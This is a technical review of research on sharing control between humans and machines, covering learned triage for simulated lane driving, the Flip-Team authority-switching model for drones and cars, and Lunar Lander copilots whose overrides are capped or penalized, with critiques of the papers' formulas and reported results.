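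The values of the two options are the quantities *Q*(*s*, human) and *Q*(*s*, machine) introduced earlier, and the triage policy picks the lower. The future costs they include depend on who will be driving later. If *g*(*s*) is the probability that the machine gets control in state *s*, then

$$q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

$$v(s) = g(s)\, Q(s,\text{machine}) + (1 - g(s))\, Q(s,\text{human})$$

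Here *c*(*s*, *a*) is the environment cost of the action, *p* is the probability of each next state, and *v*(*s*) is the expected total cost charged from state *s* to the end of the drive.

Suppose another car occupies one of the three cells ahead, the other two are clear, and the human doesn't notice cars. The human enters the car's cell one time in three, for an expected cost of about 3.3. If each step of machine control costs 1, a machine that sees and avoids the car has a total cost of 1 for that step. The triage policy therefore has the machine drive, as long as later costs are similar either way.

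The formulas include control costs but no switching cost, so the triage policy can change drivers at every step without penalty. They capture any harm from handovers only if it affects how the human drives.

### Learning from recordings of the human

The first stage uses only recordings, which list states and the human's action in each. The machine never moves the car, so this stage is safe. But the recordings show what happened with the human driving, and the method has to estimate what would happen if the machine drove some of the time.

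The method reweights the human's recorded actions to match the machine's policy. Suppose that in some state the human steers left 80% of the time and right 20%, while the machine would steer left 40% of the time and right 60%. Counting each recorded right turn three times and each left turn half gives the machine's proportions.

A network called the critic estimates the two option values, and another network, the actor, is the machine policy itself. The critic supplies an expected cost for each state, and the difference between that and how a step turned out is

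$$\delta_t = c(s_t,a_t) + v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

A positive δ means that the action went worse than expected. The method then changes the machine's adjustable numbers, θ, to make the action less likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, W_t\, r_t\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_M(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor α sets the size of the change, and *r*ₜ is the ratio from the example above, π_M/π_H for the recorded action.

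The remaining factor, *W*ₜ, corrects for where the car goes. A machine that steers differently will reach states that the human alone seldom reaches, so those states should count for more. The weight carries over from one step to the next:

$$W_t = d_t + w_{t-1} W_{t-1}$$

Here *d*ₜ is 1 if the triage policy would have given the step to the machine and 0 if to the human. The factor *w*ₜ₋₁ is the ratio *r* from the previous step if the policy would have given that step to the machine, and 1 otherwise. A state that follows a turn three times as likely under the machine therefore gets three times the weight.

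This weight is wrong. Suppose every drive has two steps, and the triage policy gives the first to the machine and the second to the human. The machine should learn only from the first step, because its choice at the second has no effect. But *W* is 1 at the first step and averages 1 at the second, so the rule trains the machine on both. The error is in the last line of the proof, which reverses the order of two matrices. A correct weight would add 1 at every step, whoever drives, and apply the result only on steps that the machine would control. As printed, the rule trains the machine partly on states that the human will handle, which is the compromise the method should avoid.

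Reweighting also can't fill gaps in the recordings, such as what follows a right turn in a state where the human never steers right. The theory therefore assumes that the human at least occasionally takes every action that the machine might take. The simulated human in the experiment breaks this assumption, because it always enters the cell that appears to have the lowest cost and chooses at random only between ties. It helps a little that a simulated human who can't tell a car from clear road enters both, so the recordings include the cost of each. But they never show anyone entering grass when clear road is available to avoid something worse two rows later, and that kind of planning is one of the main things a machine could add.

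### Learning while control switches

In the second stage, the human and the machine share the driving. At each step, the triage policy gives control to the driver with the lower option value, with random exceptions to keep the estimates for both drivers up to date. These exceptions start at 5% of steps and become rarer. Because the data now come from the pair itself, the method no longer needs reweighting. It adjusts the machine only on steps where the machine drove, but adjusts the critic on every step.

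This stage can show how the human drives after a handover, which the recordings can't. But the machine and the triage policy now make their mistakes on the road.

The printed formula for this stage also has an error. It multiplies each adjustment by *v*(*s*), which doesn't depend on the machine's action, so the adjustments average to zero and the machine learns nothing. The error doesn't affect the experiments because the program instead uses δ, which is the standard and correct choice. Straitouri and colleagues describe δ as an approximation that made training more stable.

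### What the proofs cover

The triage policy shifts as the machine improves, but Straitouri and colleagues prove that this shift can be ignored when working out how to improve the machine. A tiny change in the machine changes who drives only when the two option values are equal, and in that case the change of driver doesn't affect the cost.

They also prove that the critic's estimates in the first stage converge. The proof assumes that the triage policy stays fixed, that the critic is a linear function of the state's features, that the human's recordings cover the necessary actions, and that every drive ends. In the experiments, the triage policy keeps changing and the critic is a neural network. The researchers report that training worked well anyway, and say that a convergence proof for the whole method would be a breakthrough.

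The theory also assumes a perfect estimate of the human policy, and the experiment meets this assumption by giving the program the simulated human's true probabilities for the reweighting. The researchers themselves stress that data on human behaviour are usually scarce, but the experiment leaves out this difficulty. Its first stage uses 60,000 recorded drives, or 1.2 million human decisions.

None of these results guarantees that the trained pair does better than the human or the machine alone, so that has to be tested by experiment.

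### Three scenarios on the simulated road

The road has the same three lanes, obstacles and costs as in the earlier lane-driving experiment, but each drive lasts 20 steps and starts in light traffic. The machine sees the cell under the car and the next six rows. The simulated human looks only at the next row and picks the cheapest cell. Each scenario makes the drivers miss certain things:

| Scenario | Human misses | Machine misses | Charge per human step | Charge per machine step |
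|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Cars | Grass | 0 | 0 |
| II | Cars | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| III | Grass, and cars at the moment of switching | Stones | 1 | 0 |

A driver who misses an obstacle mistakes it for clear road. In Scenario II, the charge represents a human who wants to keep control of the driving. Scenario III represents a human whose attention lapses when control switches between human and machine.

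Straitouri and colleagues compared five methods on 1,000 test drives per scenario:

- **Human** drives alone.
- **Machine** goes through both stages of training but always has control.
- **Triage** is the full method.
- **FixSwitch** trains a triage policy in the same way but pairs the human with a frozen machine, taken from the end of Machine's first stage.
- **Opt** plans the best possible route for each drive, as a bound on what any driver could achieve.

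In Scenarios I and II, Triage had a lower average cost than Human and Machine. The machine held control for about 45% of each drive in Scenario I and about 25% in Scenario II. In Scenario III, Triage had a lower cost than FixSwitch. Each method ran once per scenario, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

Scenario I is the clearest success. It has no charges, so a lower cost can only mean less harm on the road, and each driver can take over when the other would miss something. Here the machine takes over in traffic because the human misses cars, whereas in the earlier lane-driving experiment the human took over in traffic.

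### How to read 45% and 25%

The machine's share fell from 45% in Scenario I to 25% in Scenario II, but Scenario II both added a charge of 1 and let the machine see grass. Seeing grass should have raised the machine's share. In Scenario II the machine sees everything the human sees, and more, so with no charge it could drive the whole way without loss. Isolating the charge's effect would require running Scenario II without it, which Straitouri and colleagues didn't do. The charge may well have lowered the machine's share by far more than 20 percentage points.

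The odds of each type of cell in light traffic allow a rough check on both figures. From the middle lane, the driver can enter three cells. Looking only at the next step, the better driver is:

| Cells within reach | Share of steps | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car, and a way round it | 27% | Machine | Machine |
| Grass and clear road, no car | 36% | Human | No difference |
| Any other combination | 37% | No difference | No difference |

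In Scenario I, if the machine takes every case in the first row and half of those where the driver makes no difference, it drives about 45% of the time. In Scenario II, with the charge, the human drives in every tie, so the machine drives only when a car is within reach, 27% of the time. In the outer lanes, where only two cells are within reach, the same calculation gives 47% and 18%. These estimates must match the reported figures partly by luck, since the calculation ignores everything beyond the next row and assumes traffic stays light.

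Still, it supports one of the researchers' conclusions, that in Scenario II the triage policy gives the machine control only to avoid perilous situations. They illustrate this with a single sample drive and don't report how often the machine drove with no danger nearby. A share of 25% is about what one would expect if the machine drove mostly when a car was within reach.

The table also suggests that the exact size of the charge hardly matters here. Whenever a car is within reach and avoidable, the machine saves at least 3.3 on the next step. Otherwise it saves nothing on that step, though it might save a little later by planning ahead. On this simplified view, a charge of 0.1 or 3 would produce the same division of labour as a charge of 1, because the charge mainly breaks ties in the human's favour. Its size would matter more if the human made mistakes of many different sizes.

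### Whether the plotted cost includes the charge

Straitouri and colleagues plot the "average trajectory cost" of each method but don't say whether it includes control costs. This doesn't matter in Scenario I, which has no control costs, but in Scenario II the meaning of the result depends on whether they are included.

A machine that is always in control is charged 20 per drive, and a pair in which the machine drives a quarter of the time is charged about 5. These charges are large compared with the environment costs on this road. In light traffic, a machine that saw every obstacle but looked only one row ahead would have an environment cost of 3 to 9 per drive, depending on how long it stayed in the outer lanes. The human who misses cars would have an environment cost of about 29 or 30.

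If the plotted cost includes the charge, Triage started with an advantage of about 15 over Machine, which is more than the whole environment cost of a competent machine. If it doesn't, Triage could have beaten Machine only if Machine's training fell short of what was possible. A machine that sees everything could copy the human's choice wherever the human does well, so the best such machine can't cause more harm than the best pair. Either way, Scenario II gives no reason to think a road is safer when this human shares control than when a machine that sees everything drives alone.

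The comparison with Human is sound whether or not the plotted cost includes the charge for control, because human control is free in Scenario II. Triage did less harm than Human if the charge is left out, and by an even wider margin if it is included, since Triage's plotted cost was lower despite the extra 5.

### Did training the machine for the partnership help?

In Scenarios I and II, FixSwitch did about as well as Triage. Learning when to use the machine helped, but a machine trained alone was about as good as one trained together with the triage policy. This result counts against the argument that a machine trained alone is the wrong partner.

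The design of the scenarios probably explains this. The machine's weakness is that it can't see grass, which training can't fix, so it has few compromises to undo when the human takes over the grass. Its network, with 256 hidden units, may also have had capacity to spare on such a simple road. A better test would use a machine that could learn to handle any one type of obstacle well but not all of them.

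Triage outperformed FixSwitch in Scenario III. In a sample drive, one row has a stone in the middle lane and a car in the right lane. FixSwitch hands control to the human just before that row because its machine can't see stones, but the human fails to notice the car when taking over. Triage leaves the machine in control. Straitouri and colleagues conclude that Triage did better because its machine could adapt to the human's lapses, while FixSwitch's machine was frozen.

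This explanation has two problems. First, the triage policy decides whether to keep the machine in control, and FixSwitch trains its triage policy on live handovers too, so the policy could have learned to avoid that handover without any change to the machine. Second, the frozen machine had much less training. It stopped after the 60,000 recorded drives, whereas Triage's machine went on to learn from 200,000 live ones. The extra training may not account for the gap in Scenario III, since 100,000 extra drives made little difference in Scenarios I and II. But a fair comparison would have paired the human with a machine that had learned to drive alone through both stages, such as the final version of Machine, which was already in the experiment.

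In Scenario III, triage also needed to know who drove last, but the critic's inputs describe only the road and the driver under consideration. The critic therefore can't distinguish a human who has been driving for ten steps from one who is about to take over and will miss any car ahead. It can only learn an average of the two, so it underestimates the danger of a handover and overestimates the danger of leaving the human in control. The human's lapse after a handover also violates the theory's assumption that the human policy depends only on the current state. Adding the previous driver to the state would solve both problems, because the lapse lasts a single step.

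### Pricing a person's wish to drive

In Scenario II, a penalty of 1 for each step the machine takes represents something people care about. No person set this penalty, and the simulated human has no preferences to base it on.

The form of the charge also involves assumptions about what people mind. It is the same in every state, although a driver might resent losing control at a junction and not care on an empty motorway. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams (2023)*, which deals with one-off decisions, lets the cost of a human decision vary from case to case, and a designer could let a charge for agency vary in the same way. The charge also grows with every step of machine control, but a switching cost would better represent someone who minds the interruption itself and not how long it lasts. With a charge per step, the charges for five separate one-step takeovers add up to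 no more than the charge for one five-step takeover, though many people would find the five takeovers worse.

The human has no say in when the machine takes over, either. When the machine drives 25% of the time, the human loses control on about 5 of 20 steps. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether they would feel that they had kept their agency, and Straitouri and colleagues call for tests in a real application.

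### Changing only the cost

A later simulation provides the kind of comparison that Scenarios I and II lack. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a long-running project, such as a piece of software, on which either an AI agent works alone or a person directs the work with AI help. The agent's errors come in clusters, since each error makes further ones more likely for a while. A program learns how urgently to switch between the two arrangements and how carefully the person should check the agent's work, while the agent's own policy stays fixed.

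The researchers varied only the fixed cost of human control, a number that somebody has to choose. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level shifted most of the work from the human to the agent. The share of time under human control fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began with the agent in control, and from 99.6% to 19.1% in runs that began with the human. Errors became more frequent and the final quality of the project fell, although the fall in quality did not hold in every check with other settings.

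Yan and colleagues also varied the switching cost alone. A higher cost led to fewer switches and gave more time to whoever began in control, so human time fell in runs that started with the agent and rose in runs that started with the human. The three-decision example predicted this effect, but the earlier lane-driving experiment could not isolate it.

In their results, the learned policy scored better than either fixed arrangement: −93.6 against −98.1 for the agent alone, and −94.7 against −96.0 for constant human control, with each pair compared from the same starting arrangement. Constant human control gave the highest final quality and the steadiest progress, but it scored worse than the learned policy because it also had the highest operating cost. As with Machine in Scenario II, the party that does the best work can still score worse once the score includes a charge for using it. These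 results come from a simulation whose designers chose how errors spread and how much checking helps, so the percentages don't apply directly to real projects.

### What became of the method

No later work appears to have re-run the three scenarios or extended the two-stage method. Fuchs and colleagues cite the 2021 paper and also treat the members of a team as options, but their manager chooses between agents that are already trained. Their later work on driving also starts with trained agents, and they say that a direct numerical comparison with other approaches was not possible. The 2021 paper is not in the list of conference and workshop papers on Straitouri's web page.

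A later paper with the same first and last authors, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), takes a different approach to sequential decisions. It mentions triage in one sentence of related work. In its system, an AI agent trained in advance narrows down the set of actions, and the human makes every decision from that set.

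## A drone whose human supervisor may not take over

In the lane-driving experiments, the human took control whenever the triage policy offered it, but a person supervising a drone may be looking elsewhere when it needs help. *Flip-Team*, a framework by Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, therefore treats a human takeover as an attempt that can fail. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* presents the framework's main test, which uses a simulated drone. Flip-Team takes its mathematics from *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022), which describes a contest where two opponents repeatedly seize control of the same system. In Flip-Team, the human and the machine instead minimise the same charged total.

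### Four combinations at every step

At each step, the human and the machine can each stay idle or try to change who has control. If the human has control, it passes to the machine only when both try to change it at the same step, so the human can keep it by staying idle. If the machine has control and the human tries to take over, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, or with certainty if the machine requests a handover at the same step. The machine's request has no effect if the human stays idle.

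Trying to take over costs the human *h*, and requesting a handover costs the machine *a*. These are switching costs, except that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Write *V*_H for the expected charged total of all later steps if the human has control next, and *V*_M for the same total if the machine does. While the machine has control, the four combinations have these expected costs:

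| Human | Machine | Expected cost | With *p* = 0.7 | With *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | *V*_M | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Idle | Requests handover | *V*_M + *a* | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Takes over | Idle | *pV*_H + (1 − *p*)*V*_M + *h* | 2.48 | 2.66 |
| Takes over | Requests handover | *V*_H + *h* + *a* | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The last two columns show an example with *V*_H = 2, *V*_M = 2.6, *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2. A supervisor whose attempts succeed 70% of the time should try to take over without a request from the machine. At 40%, the total cost is lower if the machine also requests a handover. The request costs 0.2 but makes the transfer certain, which is worth more when the supervisor is less reliable.

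### The threshold for taking over alone

Let *D* = *V*_M − *V*_H, the amount that human control would save. A unilateral takeover is at least as good as leaving the machine in control if *pD* ≥ *h*. It is at least as good as an agreed handover if the expected loss from a failed attempt, (1 − *p*)*D*, is no more than the cost of the machine's request, *a*. Together, these conditions require

$$\frac{h}{p} \le D \le \frac{a}{1-p}$$

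Some value of *D* can satisfy both only if *h*(1 − *p*) ≤ *ap*, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{h}{h+a}$$

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. When *p* is exactly 0.6, a unilateral takeover can be best only if *D* is 0.5. When *p* is 0.7, it is best for any *D* between about 0.43 and 0.67.

Passing the threshold is therefore necessary for unilateral takeovers to be optimal, but not sufficient. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes a 40-step example in which costs of 0.35 and 0.2 put the threshold at 0.636. Unilateral takeovers first became optimal near *p* = 0.68, because at lower values the range was too narrow to include any value of *D* that arose. At *p* = 0.9, they were optimal in 32 of the 40 steps.

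Below the threshold, the human should still get control if *D* exceeds *h* + *a*, but through an agreed handover. The printed policy wrongly calls for a handover as soon as *D* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.29 when *p* is 0.3, so it would make a handover that costs 0.5 and saves only 0.3. The proof in *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) compares an agreed handover with a unilateral takeover but never with leaving the machine in control. The error does not affect the threshold.

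A more practical difficulty is that an agreed handover always works in the model, however low *p* is. If *p* stands for attention, a request from the machine reaches even a very distracted supervisor, for a fixed penalty. The model covers supervisors who fail to step in unprompted, but not those who ignore a request.

### What *p* measures

The papers define *p* in different ways. *Flip Co-op* calls it the probability of human intent, adding that nobody can measure it directly and that it would be 1 if the human and the machine had the same goals. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that a human who has decided to intervene succeeds, given interface delays and rules about who has priority. The drone paper describes it as the likelihood that the human intervenes at all, which depends on trust, workload and how critical the task is. An attentive supervisor with a slow radio link would have a high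 *p* under the drone paper's definition and a low one under *Flip-Team*'s.

To estimate *p* at a given step, Banik and Hovakimyan propose looking at past runs in which the machine had control at that step and did not request a handover. The estimate is the share of those runs in which the human chose to take over. If the human stepped in at step 12 in 14 of 20 such runs, the estimate for step 12 is 0.7. They also propose an estimate that changes during a run:

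$$\hat p_k = \lambda\, \hat p_{k-1} + (1-\lambda)\, o_k$$

Here *o*ₖ is 1 if the human takes over at step *k* and 0 otherwise, and a higher λ makes the estimate change more slowly. With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.6 rises to 0.64 after a takeover and falls to 0.54 after a step without one. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system should not rely on the human to step in, and it might sound an alert.

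This estimate measures how often people try to take over, but the threshold depends on how often an attempt succeeds. A watchful supervisor who intervenes in 1 run out of 20 because the drone is flying well gets an estimate of 0.05, even if every attempt would have worked. Dividing successful attempts by all attempts would fit the derivation better, though attempts may be rare. The same confusion affects the advice that a supervisor consistently above the threshold may be intervening too much, because if *p* is the chance of success, a higher value can never raise the lowest achievable cost.

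An earlier paper, *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016), models a semi-autonomous car that can act when its driver doesn't respond. A transfer of control may fail because the driver is distracted or time runs out. The car tracks the time left and signs of the driver's state, sends increasingly insistent messages, and can pull over if the transfer fails. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerts as a way to raise *p*, but the machine in their model has no option to send one or to stop safely.

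Flip-Team also assumes that attention affects only whether the human takes over, not how well they fly afterwards. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, studies how attention affects performance after the human takes over. Its simulated drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert human succeeds 90% of the time, a tired one 30% and the machine 60%. The system can't observe whether the human is tired, so it infers this from the photographs. Suppose it is 80% sure that the human is alert. One bad photograph lowers that to about 36%, and the human's chance of taking a good photograph next time falls from 78% to about 52%, below the machine's 60%. In simulations, this method used less fuel than a policy that assumed the human would tire after a fixed number of tasks. The difference was large when the human tired sooner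 than that policy assumed.

### A three-second descent

The drone in the main test moves only up and down, and has 30 steps of 0.1 seconds to descend to a target altitude. The simulated human corrects errors faster than the machine but uses more thrust. Banik and Hovakimyan set *p* to 0.3 for the first 9 steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last 8, to represent attention that peaks during the descent. A real supervisor's attention is unlikely to rise and fall like this within three seconds.

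The costs of 0.3 and 0.2 are multiplied by the squared error, which here is the squared distance from the target plus the squared vertical speed. This leaves the threshold at 0.6 but raises the cost of any transfer when the drone is far from its target or moving fast. The cost of each step is also based on the squared error, with different weights for human and machine control. Any extra cost for human control therefore disappears once the drone hovers on target, although the person still has to stay attentive. Quadratic costs like these make the best policy easy to compute.

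The researchers compared four policies over 1,000 runs with random starting positions and speeds:

| Policy | Average total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human when the error exceeds 1 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the machine's, based on the costs in the paper's table. The discussion of the results gives the same percentages, but the conclusion reports savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match the table.

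Some saving was to be expected, because the program had the exact values of *p* and every cost, so it could find a policy at least as good as leaving the starting party in control. The size of the saving depends on the numbers the researchers chose. They report only the total, so it is unclear whether the drone followed a better path or only incurred lower control costs.

The policy they describe also doesn't quite fit their theory. When the machine has control, the human tries to take over at every step until about step 21, while the machine stays idle. But *p* is 0.3 in the first nine steps, half the threshold, so an agreed handover would have had a lower cost than any takeover attempt in those steps.

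The time under human control suggests that the simulation did use repeated attempts. At a success rate of 0.3, the first success takes 3.3 attempts on average. If the machine starts in control and gets it back after step 21, the human flies for about 59% of the run. The paper gives the human's share as 56% in its table and 59% in the text. If this reading is right, the best policy for this task would cost less than 40.5.

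### Why switching on error alone did so badly

The fourth policy calls the human when the error exceeds 1 and returns control to the machine when the error falls below 1. Its cost was 21% higher than the machine's alone and 28% higher than the human's alone. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary transitions, but the policy switched only about half as often as Flip-Team, so the number of switches can't be the whole explanation.

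The timing of the calls probably matters more. An attempt to take over costs 0.3 at an error of 1 but 2.7 at an error of 3, because the cost grows with the square of the error. Suppose that at an error of 3 the rest of the flight would cost 9 under the human and 10 under the machine. Calling the human would bring the total to at least 11.7, which is more than the 10 for leaving the machine in control. As with the blurred X-ray, the machine's difficulty with a case is not enough to justify calling the human.

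In the experiment, the human alone cost only 2.4 less than the machine alone over a whole run. At the average starting error, one attempt to take over costs 1.2 and an agreed handover costs 2. Early attempts are likely to fail when *p* is 0.3, and if the error-based policy faced the same odds, it would have incurred the cost of several attempts while the machine kept flying. The researchers don't break down the 55.3, so it is unknown how much each of these effects contributed.

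Flip-Team is subject to the same control costs, but it weighs them against the expected savings over the rest of the flight. Because this calculation also accounts for how many steps remain, Flip-Team hands control back to the machine near step 21, regardless of the error.

The same rule of calling a person based on error could work well if transfers had a small fixed cost and the human were much better at recovering from large errors.

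### Lane keeping and a curved road

Banik and Hovakimyan also tested Flip-Team on a simulated car that had to stay in the centre of a straight lane for 30 steps. They compared upper bounds on the cost, which apply to any starting error of a given size. The bound was 270.19 for the machine alone, 222.54 for the human alone and 230.20 for a policy that switched at fixed intervals. For Flip-Team, it was 219.79 if the machine started and 219.54 if the human did. The headline improvement of nearly 19% is over the machine alone, and the improvement over the human alone was only a little over 1%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from letting the human drive.

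We can also learn little about unreliable supervisors from this test. Its switching costs put the threshold at two thirds, and *p* was always 0.6, so a unilateral takeover was never the best choice. The best policy would use only agreed handovers, which always succeed, so it would be the same for any lower *p*.

In *Flip Co-op*, a simulated car follows a straight road, a left bend and another straight, while *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for the bend and then falls again. With one set of costs, a human who starts in control drives the first straight, the machine drives the bend, and the human gets control back at the end. With another set, the human drives almost the whole way. The researchers use these examples to illustrate how the policy adapts, and don't compare its cost with that of the human or the machine driving alone.

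A separate technical report covers their further tests on two-dimensional navigation, remote operation and the online estimate of *p*. Banik and Hovakimyan's *Shared Autonomy*, a short abstract for a demonstration, describes a version that learns future costs from data when nobody knows them in advance. It mentions preliminary results better than those of fixed control, but gives no figures.

*Flip Co-op* also considers a human and a machine with different goals. It sets *p* to 1 and looks for a single function that captures both parties' incentives, which would make the problem much easier to solve. While the human has control, such a function exists only if both parties agree on *D*, the amount that human control would save. They can still disagree about the cost of the rest of the journey.

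## Assistants allowed only a few overrides: a lunar lander and chess

In Flip-Team, the human and the machine can each hold control for many steps at a time. Other systems leave the human in control by default and let the machine replace single actions, such as a button press in a video game or a move in chess. Their designers limit these overrides by capping their number or penalizing each one.

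Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, compared three ways to do this, mainly in the game Lunar Lander, where the player fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down gently on a landing site. At each step the human "pilot" chooses one of six engine settings, and the machine "copilot" sees this choice before deciding whether to replace it.

The triage policies for driving had less information than a copilot, because they pick a driver before anyone has acted. They can use only the average quality of a driver's actions in each state. A copilot sees every choice, so it can let nine good ones through and replace a bad tenth.

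### Tolerating actions that are close to the best

The idea of a pilot with a copilot comes from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Tan and colleagues use the earlier method as their baseline. In the 2018 version of the game, the landing site changes every time and only the pilot can see it. The copilot learns to estimate *Q*, the expected future score of each action, from the state of the lander and the pilot's current input, which gives a hint about where the pilot is heading. It then carries out whichever action is most like the pilot's among those that satisfy

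$$Q(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a') \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\right]$$

The tolerance α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the copilot always takes the action it rates best, and at 1 it accepts anything the pilot does.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated pilots. Two fly nearly perfectly except for one flaw each. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action 85% of the time, and the noisy pilot acts at random 30% of the time. The sensor pilot steers towards the landing site but never fires the main engine, so it always crashes when it flies alone.

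| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot | Score alone | Score with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% | −133 | 8 |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% | −72 | −28 |
| Sensor | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% | −479 | −82 |

When the pilot never touched the controls and the copilot flew alone, 2.6% of games ended in success and 15.6% in a crash. All three pairs therefore reached the site more often than either the pilot or the copilot alone, but none crashed less often than the copilot alone. The copilot gets the landing site from the pilot's input, but that input also contains the pilot's mistakes.

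Twelve real people showed the same trade-off in an easier version of the game, where the lander had sturdier legs. Each of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. Each pair also landed successfully more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more often.

A weakness of the tolerance rule is that it judges the pilot's action by where its value falls between those of the worst and best actions in the current state, however far apart those two are. If α = 0.4, an action must reach 60% of that range. In a safe state where the best action is worth only 0.1 more than the worst, a pilot's action halfway between them fails the test, and the copilot overrides it to save 0.05. In a dangerous state where the range is 100, an action worth 70 more than the worst passes, and the copilot lets the pilot lose 30. Replacing the rule with a charge of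 1 per override would reverse both decisions.

### A budget, a fixed penalty and a penalty that adjusts itself

In Tan and colleagues' first method, the copilot has a hard budget of *b* overrides per game. Once it has used them all, the pilot's actions always go through. The copilot's state consists of the game state, the pilot's current action and the number of overrides left.

The state should include the number of overrides left because it affects whether an override is worth making. Suppose an override would gain 3 points now, and there is a 50% chance of one later emergency in which it would gain 10. A copilot with one override left should keep it, because it is worth 5 points on average later, but a copilot with two should use one now. In general, an override is worth making if it gains more than the copilot would lose later by having one fewer. A budget is thus equivalent to a charge,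 as in the one-off decisions discussed earlier, except that the charge changes during the game.

Tan and colleagues also subtract points if the copilot tries to override after the budget has run out. Their printed algorithm checks for this too late, after the pilot's action has already replaced the copilot's, so it never penalizes an attempt made once the budget is gone. Instead, it penalizes the last override that the budget allows, which would discourage the copilot from using it. The formula in the text is correct, and the error would probably matter little because the smallest budget above zero was 25 overrides.

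The second method is a fixed penalty. Let *I* be 1 if the copilot overrides the pilot at a given step and 0 if it doesn't. The copilot learns from the adjusted score

$$\bar r = r - \lambda I$$

where *r* is the score from the game itself and λ is the penalty. Unlike the machine in the driving simulations, the copilot pays nothing for a step on which it agrees with the pilot.

Choosing λ is difficult because its effect depends on how each game awards points. A penalty of 2 may be negligible in one game and prohibitive in another. Tan and colleagues tried 13 values in Lunar Lander, from 0 to 50.

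Their third method lets the user name a target override rate *c′* instead, and finds the penalty during training. After every step it applies the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(c' - I)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the target is 10% and η is 0.01. Every override raises the penalty by 0.009, and every step without one lowers it by 0.001. If the copilot overrides 30% of the pilot's actions, the penalty rises by 0.002 per step on average. Overrides become less worthwhile, so the copilot learns to make fewer of them. At exactly 10% the rises and falls cancel out. If overrides are rarer than that, the penalty falls.

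In the underlying theory, λ can't go below zero, but the printed algorithm doesn't enforce this. If a copilot stayed under its target long enough, its penalty would become negative, rewarding overrides. That may be why Tan and colleagues write that this method encourages overrides when the rate is below the target.

### What the three methods achieved

The researchers trained copilots for four simulated pilots. One does nothing, and one is the same kind of sensor pilot as before. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action 80% of the time and the noisy pilot acts at random 25% of the time, which makes both slightly better than their 2018 counterparts. For each pilot, method and setting, the researchers trained ten copilots and tested each in 100 games. They plotted the average score against the override rate, which is a good way to compare the methods because a copilot that overrides more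 would be expected to score more.

For nearly every pilot, the fixed penalty reached the best score with the fewest overrides, and it clearly outperformed the 2018 rule. It also did best in Super Mario Bros., a harder game in which the researchers used only a noisy pilot. The copilot achieved a nearly optimal score there while overriding 21% of the pilot's actions. Overrides weren't rare, but if this pilot pressed buttons at random as often as the one in Lunar Lander, the copilot overrode it only about as often as it made mistakes.

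The hard budget did very badly with the laggy pilot, whose games last much longer than the others'. A budget of 100 overrides covers a third of a 300-step game but only a tenth of a 1,000-step game. A penalty for each override would have let the number of overrides grow with the length of the game. With the other three pilots, the budget did about as well as the 2018 rule and worse than the two kinds of penalty.

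The self-adjusting penalty produced high scores and many overrides, almost regardless of the target. Even copilots trained with targets of 0%, 10% or 20% scored far higher than the pilot alone. Tan and colleagues concede that the method doesn't suit users who want very few overrides, and explain that a copilot will still override if the benefit exceeds the penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, because with a target of zero, every override raises the penalty and nothing lowers it. With enough training, the penalty should become too large for any override to be worthwhile. Training probably ended before the penalty grew that large.

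This weakens the case for the self-adjusting method, which is appealing because a user could ask to lose control no more than 10% of the time without knowing anything about the game's points. The copilot doesn't reliably stay within such a limit. Tan and colleagues present their work as both outperforming the 2018 rule and removing the need to tune an obscure setting by hand, but neither of their methods does both. The fixed penalty that outperforms the rule still needs tuning, and the self-adjusting penalty does only about as well as the rule.

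Tan and colleagues put a demonstration online but didn't run an experiment with people. They plot each pair's score with the pilot's unaided score and the best score they achieved in the game, but they don't include the score of a copilot flying alone. The pair whose pilot does nothing comes closest to that comparison, since the copilot has to make every manoeuvre.

### Where the overrides fall

With the sensor pilot and a penalty of 2, the copilot overrode more often when the lander was falling fast or tilting steeply, and less often at the start of the descent and near the ground. It did not override more often when the lander was spinning fast. Tan and colleagues suggest that the copilot prevents spins from developing, which would leave few fast spins to correct.

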